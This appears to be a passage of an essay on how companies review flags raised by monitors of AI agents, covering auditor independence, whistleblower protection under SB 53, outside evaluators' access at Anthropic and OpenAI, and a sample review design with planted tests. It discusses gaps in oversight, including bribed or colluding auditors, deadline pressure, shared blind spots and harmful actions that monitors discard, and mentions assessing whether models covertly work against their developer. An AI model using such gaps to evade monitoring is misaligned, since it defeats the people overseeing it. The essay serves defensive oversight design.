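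Few people should therefore know which flags are tests, and those people should gain nothing from high scores on them. Good tests also take a lot of work to make, because an agent's transcript contains far more detail than an X-ray image, and all of it has to look real in a staged one.

### Reporting lines and the right to stop

None of these measures protects an honest auditor whose manager wants the flag closed. American nuclear regulations address this by requiring people responsible for quality to report high enough in the organisation to be independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA give control of all safety waivers to an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Before the Challenger accident, one manager had been able to impose a launch constraint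 and then waive it.

In AI review, auditors should report to someone who has no release date to meet. Boeing's experience after the aviation reform law suggests that this person should also decide the auditors' pay. The drawback of this independence is that auditors outside the product team hear less about what its agents normally do.

A right to stop work lets an employee halt an operation without first convincing a superior. Such rights are common in the oil industry, and workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had one in April 2010, but nobody used it to prevent the blowout that killed 11 of them. The crew had misread a pressure test and believed the well was safe. The right helps people who recognise a danger and would otherwise stay silent, but not those who have talked themselves out of their doubts.

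### Protected reporting

If an auditor's own managers ignore her, she may have to take the problem to someone above them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the regulator or the accountants did. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly.

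California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people who review AI agents. It covers frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

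Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. In a small review team, though, the details of a report may reveal who made it.

The Act protects an auditor's report only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order to close one doubtful flag about a switched-off log would rarely qualify. However, the Act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer has promised in its framework that people will properly review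 flags, an auditor whose manager tells her to close them unread has a stronger case. A contractor who does the same work may have no protection, because the Act refers to employees.

### What an outsider can find

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company for promotion and may ask questions that nobody inside thinks of. OpenAI has described outside assessments as protection against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that outsiders can test safety claims with methods the developer didn't use.

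METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best example of outside review so far. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has a warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that it had not reached the threshold, and then invited METR to check.

METR was able to compare Anthropic's public report with the private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that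 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The August report had thus understated the acceleration by sounding more certain than the company was, though it gave no false number. An outsider with only the public version could not have discovered this.

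METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and its best estimate was that models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Without the redacted evidence, readers can't judge which end of that range is more likely.

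Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could also raise it. A regulator who could read the full version could tell whether the redactions addressed that concern or hid something else.

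### Who controls the outsider's access

METR needs the companies' permission to return but doesn't rely on them for funding. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of the November assessment during the project, and the co-author declined. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that situation to withdraw from the work.

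The terms of access have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change, but readers had to take into account that an unfavourable review might not have been published.

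On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
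| Highest (METR) | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Similar to the middle tier |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, who must hold no equity in the company they assess. However, Anthropic chooses its evaluators and could end the arrangement.

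OpenAI made a similar promise but has so far delivered less. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators. The company committed to embedding outside assessors, and said it was finalising contracts, in its 9 October statement about the three dismissed researchers, which Financial Express reproduced. It announced four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

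| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Four months, with rules on what it may publish from talks with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of trial-and-error training | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
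| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

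These limits matter more for studying auditors than for studying models. Apollo can test a model without speaking to anyone, but the only evidence that an auditor was pressured is often her own account. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an auditor's account were the only evidence that her manager had told her to clear the queue, Apollo could publish it only after OpenAI had learned what she said and confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could still disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

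Apollo will also see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, so it could compare some flags with the verdicts people reached. But none of the four claims it has agreed to assess is about those verdicts. thezvi notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Outsiders can also be short of time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. An assessor who reads AI summaries of an AI agent's actions has the same problem as the company's own auditors.

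Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, will make some assessments mandatory by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend on whether developers can choose a lenient auditor, and on whether the auditor tests how people handle flags or only reads the policy for handling them.

### A review design for 50 flags a week

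The measures can be combined for a hypothetical team that closes 50 flags a week. The company divides the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the monitor's thresholds and the rules for closing flags | A security manager with no release targets | May not judge flags |
| Judging flags | Two auditors, with software assigning each flag at random | May not swap flags or see who ran the agent |
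| Rereading ten closed flags a week | A reviewer from an outside firm, which the board hires | Gives a verdict before seeing the auditor's |
| Planting five tests a week | A tester who works for neither the auditors nor the security manager | Keeps a sealed list of the tests |
| Overruling an escalation | The head of safety together with a board member | Must give written reasons, which the company keeps |

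Each auditor judges about 25 ordinary flags a week. Both also receive all five tests, at different times, so the company learns about each auditor twice as fast as it would if it split the tests between them. If both auditors often miss the same tests, the company learns that their errors have a shared cause.

Suppose an auditor used to catch 90% of the tests but now catches only 60%. She will miss two of the five in an average week, but an auditor who still catches 90% will occasionally miss two as well, so the company has to wait until her misses are too numerous to be bad luck. The table uses the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of each number of misses, assuming the tests are independent. In each row, the threshold for an investigation is a number of misses that a 90% auditor would reach only about 1% of the time.

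| Weeks of tests | Tests | Investigate if she misses at least | Chance of investigating a 90% auditor | Chance of noticing a 60% auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 1.3% | 78% |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 1.1% | 87% |
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 0.9% | 93% |

Four weeks is a reasonable compromise. If the company counts misses every four weeks, it will probably notice the decline at the end of the first full period. That could be almost eight weeks after the decline began, if it began just after a period started. An auditor who stays at 90% has about a 14% chance of at least one unnecessary investigation in a year, so the company should talk with her about her workload and recheck her recent closures, not accuse her.

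If one of her 25 ordinary flags each week is real, she will let through an average of 1.6 harmful actions during a four-week delay, compared with 0.4 at her old rate. A milder decline takes much longer to notice. If her catch rate falls only to 80%, the tests have about a 20% chance of revealing it in each four-week period, so the average wait is about 20 weeks. Splitting the tests between the two auditors would double all these times, and a team of five that shared five tests would need 20 weeks to collect the same evidence about each person.

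The tests and outside review add about 80% to the work of judging flags. At half an hour per transcript, judging 50 flags takes 25 hours a week. Reading the tests adds five hours, the outside review adds another five, and building five convincing tests adds perhaps ten, which brings the total to about 45 hours.

### Compromises the design would miss

The design should catch an auditor who has stopped reading, but it would probably miss one who has taken a bribe to close a single flag, since she would still do well on the planted tests. The outside reviewer has a 20% chance of drawing that flag, and if the reviewer recognises 70% of harmful actions, the chance of detection is 14%. Under the honesty condition, dismissal would have to cost her about $307,000 to make a $50,000 bribe unattractive. Rereading every closed flag in the few most dangerous categories would raise the chance of detection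 to 70% for those flags and lower the required loss to about $21,000.

Collusion is harder now that it requires more people, but a tester could still tell an auditor friend which flags are staged. The auditor could then keep a high score while ignoring the real flags. The company could reduce this risk by having the outside firm prepare some of the tests.

Undue pressure could also go unnoticed if it comes only before a release. An auditor might do well on tests in quiet weeks but close every doubtful case in the last three days before the deadline. Spreading the tests evenly would hide this, so the tester should plant extra ones when deadlines are near. If the head of safety and the board member both want the release to go ahead, there will still be written reasons for overruling an auditor, but someone outside the company must be entitled to read them.

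The design also doesn't catch a mistaken standard that everyone shares, because the tester decides which staged actions count as harmful. If the whole company regards switched-off logs as normal, no test will include them, and both auditors will score well while closing real flags about them. The design also misses attacks that nobody at the company has thought of, and harmful actions that the monitor or its filters discard before they become one of the 50 flags.
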